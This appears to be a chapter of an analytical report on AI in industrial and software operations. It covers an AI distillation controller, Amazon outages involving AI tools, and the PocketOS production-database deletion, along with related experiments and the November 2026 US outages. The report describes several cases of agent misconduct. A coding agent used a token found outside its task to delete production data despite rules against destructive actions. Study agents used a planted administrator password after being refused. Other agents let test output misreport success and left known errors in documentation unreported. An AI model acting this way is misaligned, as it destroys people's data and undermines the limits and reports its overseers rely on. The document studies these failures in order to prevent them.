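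The tower had no automatic high-level cut-off, which could have stopped the feed without an agent or a calculation. Fitting one would have required dealing with the swings in level first, because otherwise it would have interrupted most start-ups and given the operators good reason to ask for a higher limit or a way to switch it off.

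## ENEOS Materials, 2022: AI control of a column that operators had run by judgement

Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, managed the liquid level in a distillation column by hand, as the Texas City operators often did. Starting in January 2022, the plant let an AI controller set two of the column's valves for 35 days, and it later made the controller part of routine operation. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation, whose synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, supplied the controller and had developed its algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

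The case is strong evidence that AI can take over some work that depends on tacit skill. However, this AI was much narrower than an agent built on a language model. It read instruments and set two valves, but it could not read a procedure or ask anyone a question.

### Why operators set the valves by hand

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Steam and waste heat from elsewhere in the plant heat the column. Waste heat is cheap, but its supply varies. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature can disturb the column. Operators had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure while using as much waste heat as they could.

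Plants normally leave this kind of work to PID control (short for proportional-integral-derivative), which the engineer Nicolas Minorsky proposed in 1922. A PID controller repeatedly compares a measurement with a target and uses the gap between them, called the error, to set a valve:

valve setting = P × (error now) + I × (error added up over time) + D × (how fast the error is changing)

Engineers choose the constants P, I and D. If the level is too high, the P term opens an outlet valve in proportion to the error. The I term opens it further the longer the error lasts. The D term starts closing the valve when the level is falling quickly, so that it doesn't drop below the target.

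A basic loop like this uses one measurement to move one valve. At Yokkaichi, the two valves had to serve several goals at once, and a change that saved steam could upset the level. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID control works poorly when there are multiple disturbances and when targets change often. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and adjusts the PID targets, but it works poorly with rapid vaporisation and with changes in raw materials or machinery.

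The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with both methods, so operators set them by judgement. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (Chemical Processing) that the results depended on the operator's expertise.

### How Yokogawa built the controller

Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state of the system. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Here, the state was a set of plant readings and the action was a setting for each valve. A simple reward might add points for pure product, subtract some for steam use, and subtract many more if the liquid level left its permitted range.

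In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute calls the design of this reward the key to the method and attributes the controller's reliability to the process-control knowledge built into it. The software learned its own way to run the column, but people who understood the process had to define good operation.

Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information and used it to train the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Hasegawa says FKDPP needed only about 30 learning trials.

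The team then ran the controller on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. This could expose an obviously bad setting, but it couldn't show how the column would have responded to the controller's settings, because the data recorded only responses to the operators' settings. In the next stage, the controller therefore proposed settings from live data and operators entered them by hand. The team checked the column's stability, the product's quality, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions.

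In their review, the veterans used knowledge that nobody had needed to write down. An operator who could not state a rule for setting the valves might still recognise a bad setting, much as Naur's group A saw at once what was wrong with group B's patches.

The team connected the controller to the valves only after these checks. The plant kept its emergency shut-off equipment and its interlocks, which automatically block unsafe operations. Staff also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. The project took 18 months, and the controller ran the valves by itself only in the last five weeks.

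### What the companies reported

The trial ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February, and ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Everything the column produced was fit to ship, and operators had little to do except watch. However, Hasegawa writes that quality equalled that of average periods of normal operation, and that the column had already made good product except during brief upsets.

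The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, makes the broader claim that the column's steam consumption fell by about 40%. The footnote's narrower version is safer to rely on. Yokogawa published a percentage without a quantity, so it is hard to say how much the saving mattered to the plant.

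The evidence on workload is even weaker. The companies say the controller removed the need for manual inputs and reduced mental stress, but they do not report the number of hours or interventions before and after.

All of these results come from Yokogawa and its customer, both of which had reason to present the project well. Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* (2022) attributed the results and the claim of a world first to the companies. ENEOS Materials' later decisions are more persuasive than the percentages. The company would have borne the cost of impure butadiene and could have returned to manual control at any time, but it kept the controller running for about another year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and formally adopted it in March 2023. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer interview,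 staff say that the controller works within 5% of the target level and that they hope to reach 2%.

The accounts differ on what happened after the maintenance shutdown. According to the 2023 announcement, workers modified the plant and the same AI model could remain in use. Donepudi and colleagues add that the model needed no retraining. But the customer interview describes a new, more stable version that began running in April 2022, after Yokogawa had revised the model using data from the plant. Both could be true if the old version still worked but Yokogawa replaced it with a better one. In that case, most of the year's good results came from the new version and provide little evidence of how well a controller works when the plant changes and nobody updates it.

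### Later deployments

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated FKDPP agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas by absorbing them in amine. Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. The first figures showed the unit using 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions. These figures too came from the company, which was still evaluating the installation in detail.

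On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM plant control system with AI functions as standard, as Yokogawa (2026) had announced two days earlier. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes the AI as a block inside the ordinary plant controller and describes operators monitoring it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. Buying the function will therefore be much easier than it was for JSR. Each plant will still need a good model of its own process and people who can judge what the AI proposes.

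### Whether the AI learned the operators' skill

At Yokkaichi, engineers had failed to automate the valves by conventional means, and experienced operators ran them by judgement. An AI controller then did the work for a year at least as well as the plant needed, and nobody had to turn the operators' judgement into rules first. This is a clear counterexample to the idea, which Polanyi's argument about tacit knowledge can suggest, that a machine will never do a job whose rules nobody can state.

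The controller was trained on a simulated column and learned a solution of its own instead of acquiring the operators' judgement. Its solution sometimes differed from theirs. Staff told Yokogawa that it made valve movements humans would never think of, and that a person could not operate both valves at the same time. Part of its advantage may simply have been that it could coordinate two valves without getting tired. So Polanyi could still be right that the operators knew more than they could tell, but the plant did not need them to put that knowledge into words for this task.

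A controller that learns in a simulator also avoids copying the operators' bad habits, such as the overfilling at Texas City. It can overfill a simulated tower hundreds of times and lose points each time the tower overflows. It can learn to avoid dangers the operators never met, if the simulator includes them and the reward penalises them.

The column suited this approach unusually well. It obeys physical laws that engineers can model, its instruments measure results continuously, and the goals are easy to quantify. The wholesaler's invoice job has no such physical laws to model. A simulator of that job would train an agent to wait for the supplier's file only if its builder knew the file could be late, and a builder who knew that could have added it to the runbook. A simulator of Knight's router with eight identical servers would likewise have left out the critical fact that one server was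 still running old code.

### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator built from design information includes only what the documents describe. If workers added a pipe years ago and nobody updated the drawings, the controller will train on a simulated plant without the pipe. Outdated documents can also make the simulated instruments inaccurate. At Texas City, a simulator with the right tower dimensions would have shown the liquid rising to the top, but if it took the level instrument's calibration from its 1975 data sheet, it would have produced the wrong readings for hot raffinate.

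Yokogawa now also offers software, described by Donepudi and colleagues, that builds the simulator by learning from two years of the plant's records. Such a simulator could account for a forgotten pipe, because the pipe affects the data, but it would be less reliable for events missing from the records. A simulator trained on the Texas City records would have had no good basis for predicting what happened at 158 feet.

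A controller still produces a valve setting when it encounters a state unlike those it was trained on. The setting may be sensible or badly wrong, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. Yokogawa claims only that the controller can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

The safeguards that Yokogawa lists for the 2022 trial would help with some of these situations. An interlock can stop the process at a preset limit whatever the AI does, and the malfunction plan covers a breakdown of the AI system. Neither would necessarily help if the controller worked as designed but received a false reading. If a level instrument slowly began to read low, for example, the controller could keep the reading on target while the real level rose. A PID loop would have the same problem, so an independent check such as a mass balance is worth keeping with either method.

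Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to guarantee that a controller will respect a limit. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints, which a controller must never break, as still a major challenge in process control. The difficulty arises because the controller maximises its total reward, so other gains can outweigh a violation. Suppose it earns one point for every hour in which it saves steam and loses 500 each time it lets the level leave its range. A policy that saves steam for a thousand hours and breaks the limit once still comes out 500 points ahead. A larger penalty makes violations rarer, but an interlock outside the AI gives firmer protection because it enforces the limit regardless of the reward.

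### Whether the operators could still take over

During the 35 days, operators phoned one of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because they were nervous that it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller stayed on and the product stayed within specification, so their worries seem to have been unfounded. This shows a difficulty with relying on experienced people to spot an AI's errors, since a setting they would not have chosen can look strange to them whether it is clever or dangerous.

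Staff later told Yokogawa that operators had become comfortable with the controller, and one called it 100% reliable. They said that if anything went wrong, they could stop it and return to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation had meant setting them by hand, because the conventional control system could not manage them. The fallback therefore depends on a skill that operators no longer need day to day.

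In 2022 this was a safe assumption, since the operators had been setting the valves until the trial began. It becomes less safe as they retire or go years without practice. Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology at the plant's owner, named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe challenges. The staff said they gained new know-how by watching the controller, but watching may not prepare them to choose the valve settings themselves during a rainstorm.

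Yokogawa's accounts of the project report no test of how well the operators can still run the column themselves. Such a test would be fairly easy to arrange on the simulator used to train the AI. A few times a year, operators could run the simulated column with the AI off and a disturbance they had not been told about, and the plant could track whether their results got worse.

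## Amazon, 2025 and 2026: AI tools acting on wrong or missing information

Unlike the controller at Yokkaichi, which could only read instruments and set two valves, the AI tools that Amazon's engineers use can read internal documents, give advice and change running systems. These tools played a part in at least two Amazon outages. In December 2025, a coding agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment of a service that customers used. In March 2026, Amazon said that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated wiki.

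The evidence is weaker than for Knight Capital or Texas City. It consists of newspaper reports based on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon's short replies, which dispute much of the reporting. It helps show how an AI tool can contribute to an outage, but not how often this happens or whether people working without AI would have done better.

### The two outages

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they spend on computing, had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers involved did not need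 a second person's approval, which was normally required.

An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections in which a program runs. Engineers often describe it in code so that they can build a fresh copy. In a test system, deleting a faulty environment and rebuilding it can be the quickest repair. In a system that customers are using, this is safe only if the description is complete and the customers can manage without the service until the new copy is ready. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon said what Kiro was trying to fix, or what information it had about either condition.

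The other incident was one of several outages of Amazon's shopping site and app in early March. In a statement that month, Amazon said it involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki. The company did not say what the advice was or which outage it contributed to.

The worst outage of the period lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from completing purchases. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026). Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Fortune, 2026) gives no evidence that the old wiki contributed to this outage, and Amazon described the incidents as separate and unrelated. Many readers probably connected the outage with the wiki because the Fortune headline blames the wiki for the website's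 crashes.

### Where Amazon and the press disagree

| Disputed point | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AWS outages involving AI tools | At least two: one with Kiro and an earlier one with the chatbot Amazon Q Developer | Only the December disruption affected AWS; the claim about a second event is "entirely false" |
| Cause of the December outage | Engineers let Kiro act without a second person's approval | A misconfigured role gave an engineer overly broad permissions, which could happen with any tool |
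| Retail outages involving AI tools | A "trend of incidents" over several months, with AI-assisted changes among the factors | One of the recent outages, and none involved AI-written code |
| New approval rules at AWS | Mandatory peer review | Mandatory peer review for production access |
| New approval rules in the retail business | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

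A second, smaller incident probably did happen, although Amazon's replies about it seem to conflict. Amazon first told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A day after the article appeared, it denied that a second event had affected AWS at all. Both replies could be true if the second incident, which was the earlier of the two, hit only an internal system and Amazon does not count that as affecting AWS.

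The "trend of incidents" in the retail business comes from a briefing note for a meeting of engineers and refers to recent months, while Amazon's count of one covers outages over about a week. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the note's reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims. An outsider cannot tell from this how many of the earlier incidents involved AI. Amazon's claim about AI-written code also does not cover cases where an engineer types a bad command on an AI tool's advice.

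The two accounts of what caused the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected. This explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. The accounts also describe the scale differently, though Amazon's description does not contradict an interruption of 13 hours. Amazon called the event brief and extremely limited, and said it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

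The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026) argues that Amazon's explanation of user error is hard to reconcile with its adding peer review only after the incident. The argument is weak because a second reviewer also guards against people's mistakes.

The dispute over approvals in the retail business is harder to settle. The Financial Times attributes the sign-off rule to the briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, but Amazon denies introducing new requirements for AI users. Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon may have tightened the rules for risky changes regardless of whether people or AI made them, or it may have dropped a rule that the note had proposed.

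Either way, as with approval for restarts at the wholesaler, a senior engineer's sign-off would have prevented the wiki error only if that engineer knew the advice was wrong. The engineer who followed the advice was already a human check on the AI tool.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the production database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

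The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required a token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the production data and the backups stored with it.

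The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars at rental firms that no longer had any record of the bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), disputes parts of Crane's account. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available, though Railway had not made the choice obvious. Railway also kept off-site backups that Crane did not know about. Abdelwahab concedes that deleting a volume through the programming interface took effect at once, while a deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

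When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked whether other environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot's own report. A model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what led to the action. But Railway's account confirms the request, the token and that the volume held production data.

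Judging by its actions, the agent also assumed that deleting the volume would fix the mismatch, that finding a token entitled it to use the token, and that PocketOS could do without whatever the volume held. It could have checked much of this. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, whereas Marta's rule about the invoice job was not written down.

Asking would have helped even though Crane did not know what the token could do. A request to delete a volume to fix a login problem would have made most people ask which volume and why.

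Accounts differ somewhat on how clear the agent's instructions were. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, attribute the deletion partly to the fact that the task's limit to staging was not enforced. Crane says that Cursor's rules and the project's own rules both told the agent not to take destructive actions unless a user requested them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the public account does not reconstruct or audit the instructions the agent received, so it is hard to know how much a better instruction would have helped.

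Ji and colleagues also tested this kind of guess. They built 69 routine maintenance tasks and varied the wording of the requests while keeping the system and the correct action the same. Across five combinations of agent and model, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the actions on the wrong object. Describing the system as shared or production barely made agents less willing to act. The researchers made many requests vague on purpose, so agents probably make fewer such errors in ordinary work. The finding about production systems is still worrying for anyone who expects agents to be more careful when mistakes would do more harm.

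### Missing knowledge and excessive permissions

Imagining each of the three incidents with only the knowledge or only the permissions changed helps show how far permissions were to blame. Permissions are a tempting explanation for all three because companies can restrict them today.

Correct information would probably have prevented the error in the wiki incident. Narrower permissions might not have stopped it, because the engineer may have needed the same access to do the job properly, but they could have reduced the damage. Amazon said its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have.

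In the Kiro case, by contrast, the evidence points to weak access controls more than missing knowledge. A role with fewer permissions or a second approval could have stopped the deletion, regardless of what information Kiro had. Kiro may also have lacked knowledge, such as how long the rebuild would take, but that is a guess. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a person who knew the service might not have chosen to delete it.

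Either change would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. A token limited to managing domains could not have deleted the volume, and an agent told that the volume held production data would presumably not have deleted it.

Broad permissions do no harm when the agent happens to be right. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals for their coding agents on machines with credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developers who had recently created them intended to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents. The same permissions would have allowed an agent to delete a table that mattered. This is a single anonymised story, but it suggests why a company may not discover such permissions until an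 agent makes a mistake.

Restricting permissions also has limits, because an agent must be able to change things to do useful work. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models tasks containing hidden hazards in nine kinds of database. With the narrower permissions that database makers recommend, agents stopped losing original records on two systems, Valkey and Kafka. On four others, including the widely used PostgreSQL and MySQL, the losses hardly changed, because agents could still delete individual records. Larger models might have made fewer of these mistakes, but the same permissions would still have let them delete records.

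Agents also occasionally got around the restrictions. Kaya and colleagues had planted an administrator's password in an ordinary table. Under the narrower permissions, agents read and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. One model, however, used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw the password. The agent at PocketOS used the token in a similar way.

Excessive permissions can themselves result from missing knowledge. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. At Amazon, the engineer's permissions were broader "than expected", so someone was mistaken about the role. A company can review permissions more easily than it can find every unwritten rule about its systems, because software can list what each role and token allows. But someone still has to read the list and know which permissions are dangerous.

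### Why an outdated record can be worse than none

An agent with no instructions for a task may search the system, try something small or ask a person, and any of these can lead it to the right answer. With outdated documentation, the agent has less reason to do any of them because it already seems to have an answer. The wiki at Amazon may have had this effect. If it had contained nothing on the subject, the AI tool might have told the engineer that it did not know, though it might also have made something up.

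An AI tool can make it harder to notice that a record is outdated. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may see the date, a dead link or the name of a colleague who left years ago. The tool's advice based on that page can omit all of these and sound as current as any other answer. Amazon did not say whether its engineer saw the wiki itself. It said the tool "inferred" the advice, so the tool may have introduced part of the error.

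A record that is usually right can still lead an agent to make more mistakes. Suppose an agent without a record checks the facts half the time and guesses otherwise, and half of its guesses are wrong. It makes a mistake in 25% of cases. Suppose also that an agent with a record relies on it and never checks. If the record is right 70% of the time, the agent makes a mistake in 30% of cases. In this invented example, the record reduces mistakes only if it is right more than 75% of the time. If the agent sometimes checked the record against the system, a less accurate record would be enough.

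Experiments suggest that coding agents follow written instructions about as readily as this example assumes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In a study by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents chose the better way of writing code in every scored decision when a written standard recommended it, in 33% of decisions when there was no standard, and in none when the standard recommended a worse way. Xu and Wu found that agents followed instructions that conflicted with the existing code in 90.1% of choices, and that a single sentence telling them to give priority to the code reversed this. That sentence would not help in cases like the invoice job, where the system itself gives no sign of the right practice.

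Mehtiyev and colleagues ran an experiment with real context files from three software projects. In each project, programmers had moved some files but left the old location in the instructions. Two Claude models fixed bugs with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed. One outdated line gave a command for testing the program, and agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents had usually shortened its output in a way that made the computer report success. In 19 of 40 runs, the first command Claude Sonnet 5.5 used to check its repair ran no tests.

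Even so, the agents fixed the bug in 79 of these 80 runs, the same number as with the line corrected or removed. Sonnet typically took 5.8 steps with the correct command and 7.8 with the outdated one. It also took 7.8 with no command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. An outdated line about a file that the tasks did not require had no detectable effect. So stale documentation is not always worse than none, and deleting every doubtful line would remove useful information.

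Agents recovered easily here because the old folder no longer existed, and those that read the output could usually see this. The danger is greater when following the old instruction appears to work. *Codified Context* (2026), a report on using agents in a large software project, describes an outdated combat specification that named data fields the programmers had since replaced. An agent that relied on it connected the damage calculations to the old code. Kaya and colleagues describe a more destructive case at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. An agent ran a command to remove infrastructure using a stale state file, which is where the tool Terraform records what it manages. The command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. AWS support restored the data a day later from an internal copy.

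Agents that discover an outdated instruction do not reliably report it. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, agents followed an outdated path in 133 runs where the context file still contained the outdated line, and they found the right path in 130 of them. They mentioned the mismatch in their final message in only 21, and never corrected the file or suggested that someone should. Nobody had asked them to maintain the documentation, though companies can assign that job. Until they do, an agent can learn how the system works and finish its task while leaving the error in the file for the next agent.

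## The US outages of November 2026: changes to old systems with unknown dependencies

In November 2026, several large American computer systems failed within about a week. On 13 November, the network that carries radar and radio signals to air traffic controllers became unstable. Over the next few days, customers had trouble reaching several large banks, and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

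No official account attributes the air traffic failure to an AI agent. The failure is evidence that a routine upgrade at one remote site can disrupt a whole network when nobody knows which systems depend on which. AI may have contributed indirectly to the bank and NSA outages. A senator's office and some unnamed sources linked them to hurried fixes for flaws AI had found, but there is little public evidence for that link.

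### How one installation disrupted 17 control centres

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is replacing the old copper lines in its communications network with optical fibre. L3Harris, the contractor that has run the network since 2002, is doing the work. On 21 October, one of its technicians tried unsuccessfully to install a new router (a device that directs traffic between parts of a network) at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

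The technician returned on Friday 13 November and had trouble again. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained why in testimony to a House subcommittee on 1 December. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that a fault in the main fibre line, which the technician did not know about, kept the router from configuring itself properly. "He ultimately forced it through," Bedford said, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). This started a chain reaction on a backup copper line, and a flood of messages spread across the network.

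The FAA estimated the flood at roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*), or just 200 to 250 a second, which modern equipment should handle easily. But parts of the FAA's network still use time-division multiplexing, an old telephone technology that gives each connection a fixed turn on a shared line, and the flood destabilised this equipment. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio signals came and went at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. At times the trouble affected both the main and the backup lines.

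The FAA halted departures across the country at 3:54 p.m. and lifted the order at 8:15, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026). It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all landed safely. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas.

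News outlets published very different counts of the flights affected. The best figure is the FAA's own, about 12,462 cancellations, though the agency warned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026), a Reuters report, gives more than 18,000, but for disrupted flights rather than cancellations. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, reports nearly 20,000 cancellations, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's total.

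### What the FAA and its suppliers dispute

The contractor's explanation differs from Bedford's. In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, "compounded" by a recent upgrade of a line from copper to fibre. The statement does not mention a faulty fibre line or a technician who forced an installation through.

Both explanations could be right. A bad installation would normally take only one site offline, and the incompatibility could explain why this one disrupted centres across the country. Bedford similarly told the subcommittee that the unexpected result pointed to a "design flaw", which neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time" (quoted in Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). He did not list the three elements, but the most likely candidates are the forced installation,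 the faulty fibre and the mismatched routers.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the maker of the new device, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. HPE also says the device is a bridge between old telephone circuits and modern networks, not a router. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer, which it has not named, for a software change, and HPE says it is not that manufacturer. The FAA is replacing old Cisco routers, so the request may have gone to Cisco, which has refused to comment.

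All of these parties have an interest in avoiding blame. L3Harris has a $1.7 billion contract for the upgrade, HPE sells the device, and the FAA was responsible for supervising the work while its parent department was asking Congress for $50 billion. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes the bad installation as only the preliminary root cause. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that a day after Bedford's testimony, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris, and the department asked its inspector general to investigate the company. None of these accounts gives the technician's side, so it is hard to know why continuing seemed reasonable at the time, as it is with Knight Capital's engineers.

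If Bedford is right, the technician didn't know two things. One was that the fibre line had a fault. Testing the line could have revealed it, and more trouble on the second attempt after the first had failed was a good reason to stop and test. The other was that forcing the configuration at El Dorado could flood the network. Controllers hundreds of miles away depended on the El Dorado equipment working properly on a backup line, and apparently nobody knew this. L3Harris says the problem had gone undetected through "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification".

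So there was probably no veteran like Marta who could have warned the technician about the flood. Asking somebody could still have prevented it. Even a supervisor who did not know about the risk of a flood could have told the technician to leave the old connection in place and send someone to check the fibre, if they had heard that the new device had failed twice at the site.

### Why thousands of successful upgrades proved little

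The FAA had already converted 3,700 lines from copper to fibre and had 1,500 left. The government said 68 similar Juniper devices had been installed without problems. An AI agent with access to this job history would have had good reason to treat the El Dorado installation as routine, and the technician may well have thought the same.

Sixty-eight successful installations are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. If each installation had a 1% chance of causing a flood, the chance of 68 in a row without one would be 0.99^68, or about 50%. A procedure far too dangerous for a national air traffic network could therefore easily have produced the same record.

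The 3,700 conversions are a much larger sample, but most of them may not have tested the conditions that mattered. Suppose that a flood needs three things at once, such as a faulty fibre line, a particular pair of routers and a technician who forces the configuration, and that each is present at one site in 20, independently of the others. All three would occur together at one site in 8,000. The FAA would have a 63% chance of completing 3,700 conversions without encountering such a site, and a 48% chance of encountering at least one across all 5,200. These numbers are invented, and real conditions are seldom independent, but the example shows how a fault can stay hidden through years of competent work and then appear even though no one has become careless.

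The earlier work had also gone less smoothly than the totals suggest. L3Harris wrote that it had moved thousands of sites to fibre "largely without service interruption", so there had been some interruptions. An Associated Press story carried by MPR News says that a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier "also acted up", but doesn't say whether this happened before 13 November. If it did, the FAA and L3Harris had evidence more useful than the many successes. In 2009, an FAA outage delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of the two companies that later formed L3Harris.

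Past successes are mostly evidence about sites that resemble the earlier ones. By the afternoon of 13 November, the router had failed to install once at El Dorado and was now failing to configure itself, which already suggested that this site was different. The earlier start-ups at Texas City had given operators similar false confidence. An agent that estimates risk from a log of completed jobs will repeat this mistake unless it gives much more weight to trouble on the current job than to the average result of past jobs.

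Some precautions would have helped even though nobody knew about the dependency. The technician did the work on a Friday afternoon. If L3Harris had scheduled it for three in the morning, the same flood would have delayed far fewer passengers, and the FAA has since said it will review when it schedules work at remote sites. The network could also have cut off any site that sent far too many connection attempts. Blocking the two sites eventually solved the problem, and Duffy faulted L3Harris for taking too long to find them. The FAA has since switched off the responsible function on more than 60 other Juniper devices and stopped installing new ones.

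### The bank and NSA outages

In the week after the ground stop, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the NSA all had outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked all of these outages to badly installed patches (changes that correct faults in existing software). According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), which reports the claim, AI models were finding security flaws quickly, and technical staff made mistakes as they rushed to patch them before attackers with similar models could use them.

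The Washington Sun reported much the same, citing three unnamed people. They said bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, summarises the story and adds that her publication had not verified it. The two reports may not be independent, because Warner's office could have got its information from the same private conversations.

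The companies' own explanations are vaguer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug", which could mean a faulty patch or a mistake that had been in the code for ten years. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Brett Goldstein (2026), a cybersecurity professor and former Pentagon official, lists the causes that organisations gave for the month's outages as a fix he describes as months old, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. None of these is clearly a hurried security patch.

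Senior officials denied that the failures were connected. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called them "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each had a different cause. These statements don't confirm what Warner's office said, but they are compatible with it, since two banks could break two different programs while hurrying for the same reason.

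Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything", beyond saying that patches had caused outages. His judgement is fair, because none of these accounts identifies a particular patch, the flaw it was meant to fix or the program it broke. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a patch failed because it was rushed or for some ordinary reason, so the link to AI, though plausible, remains unproven.

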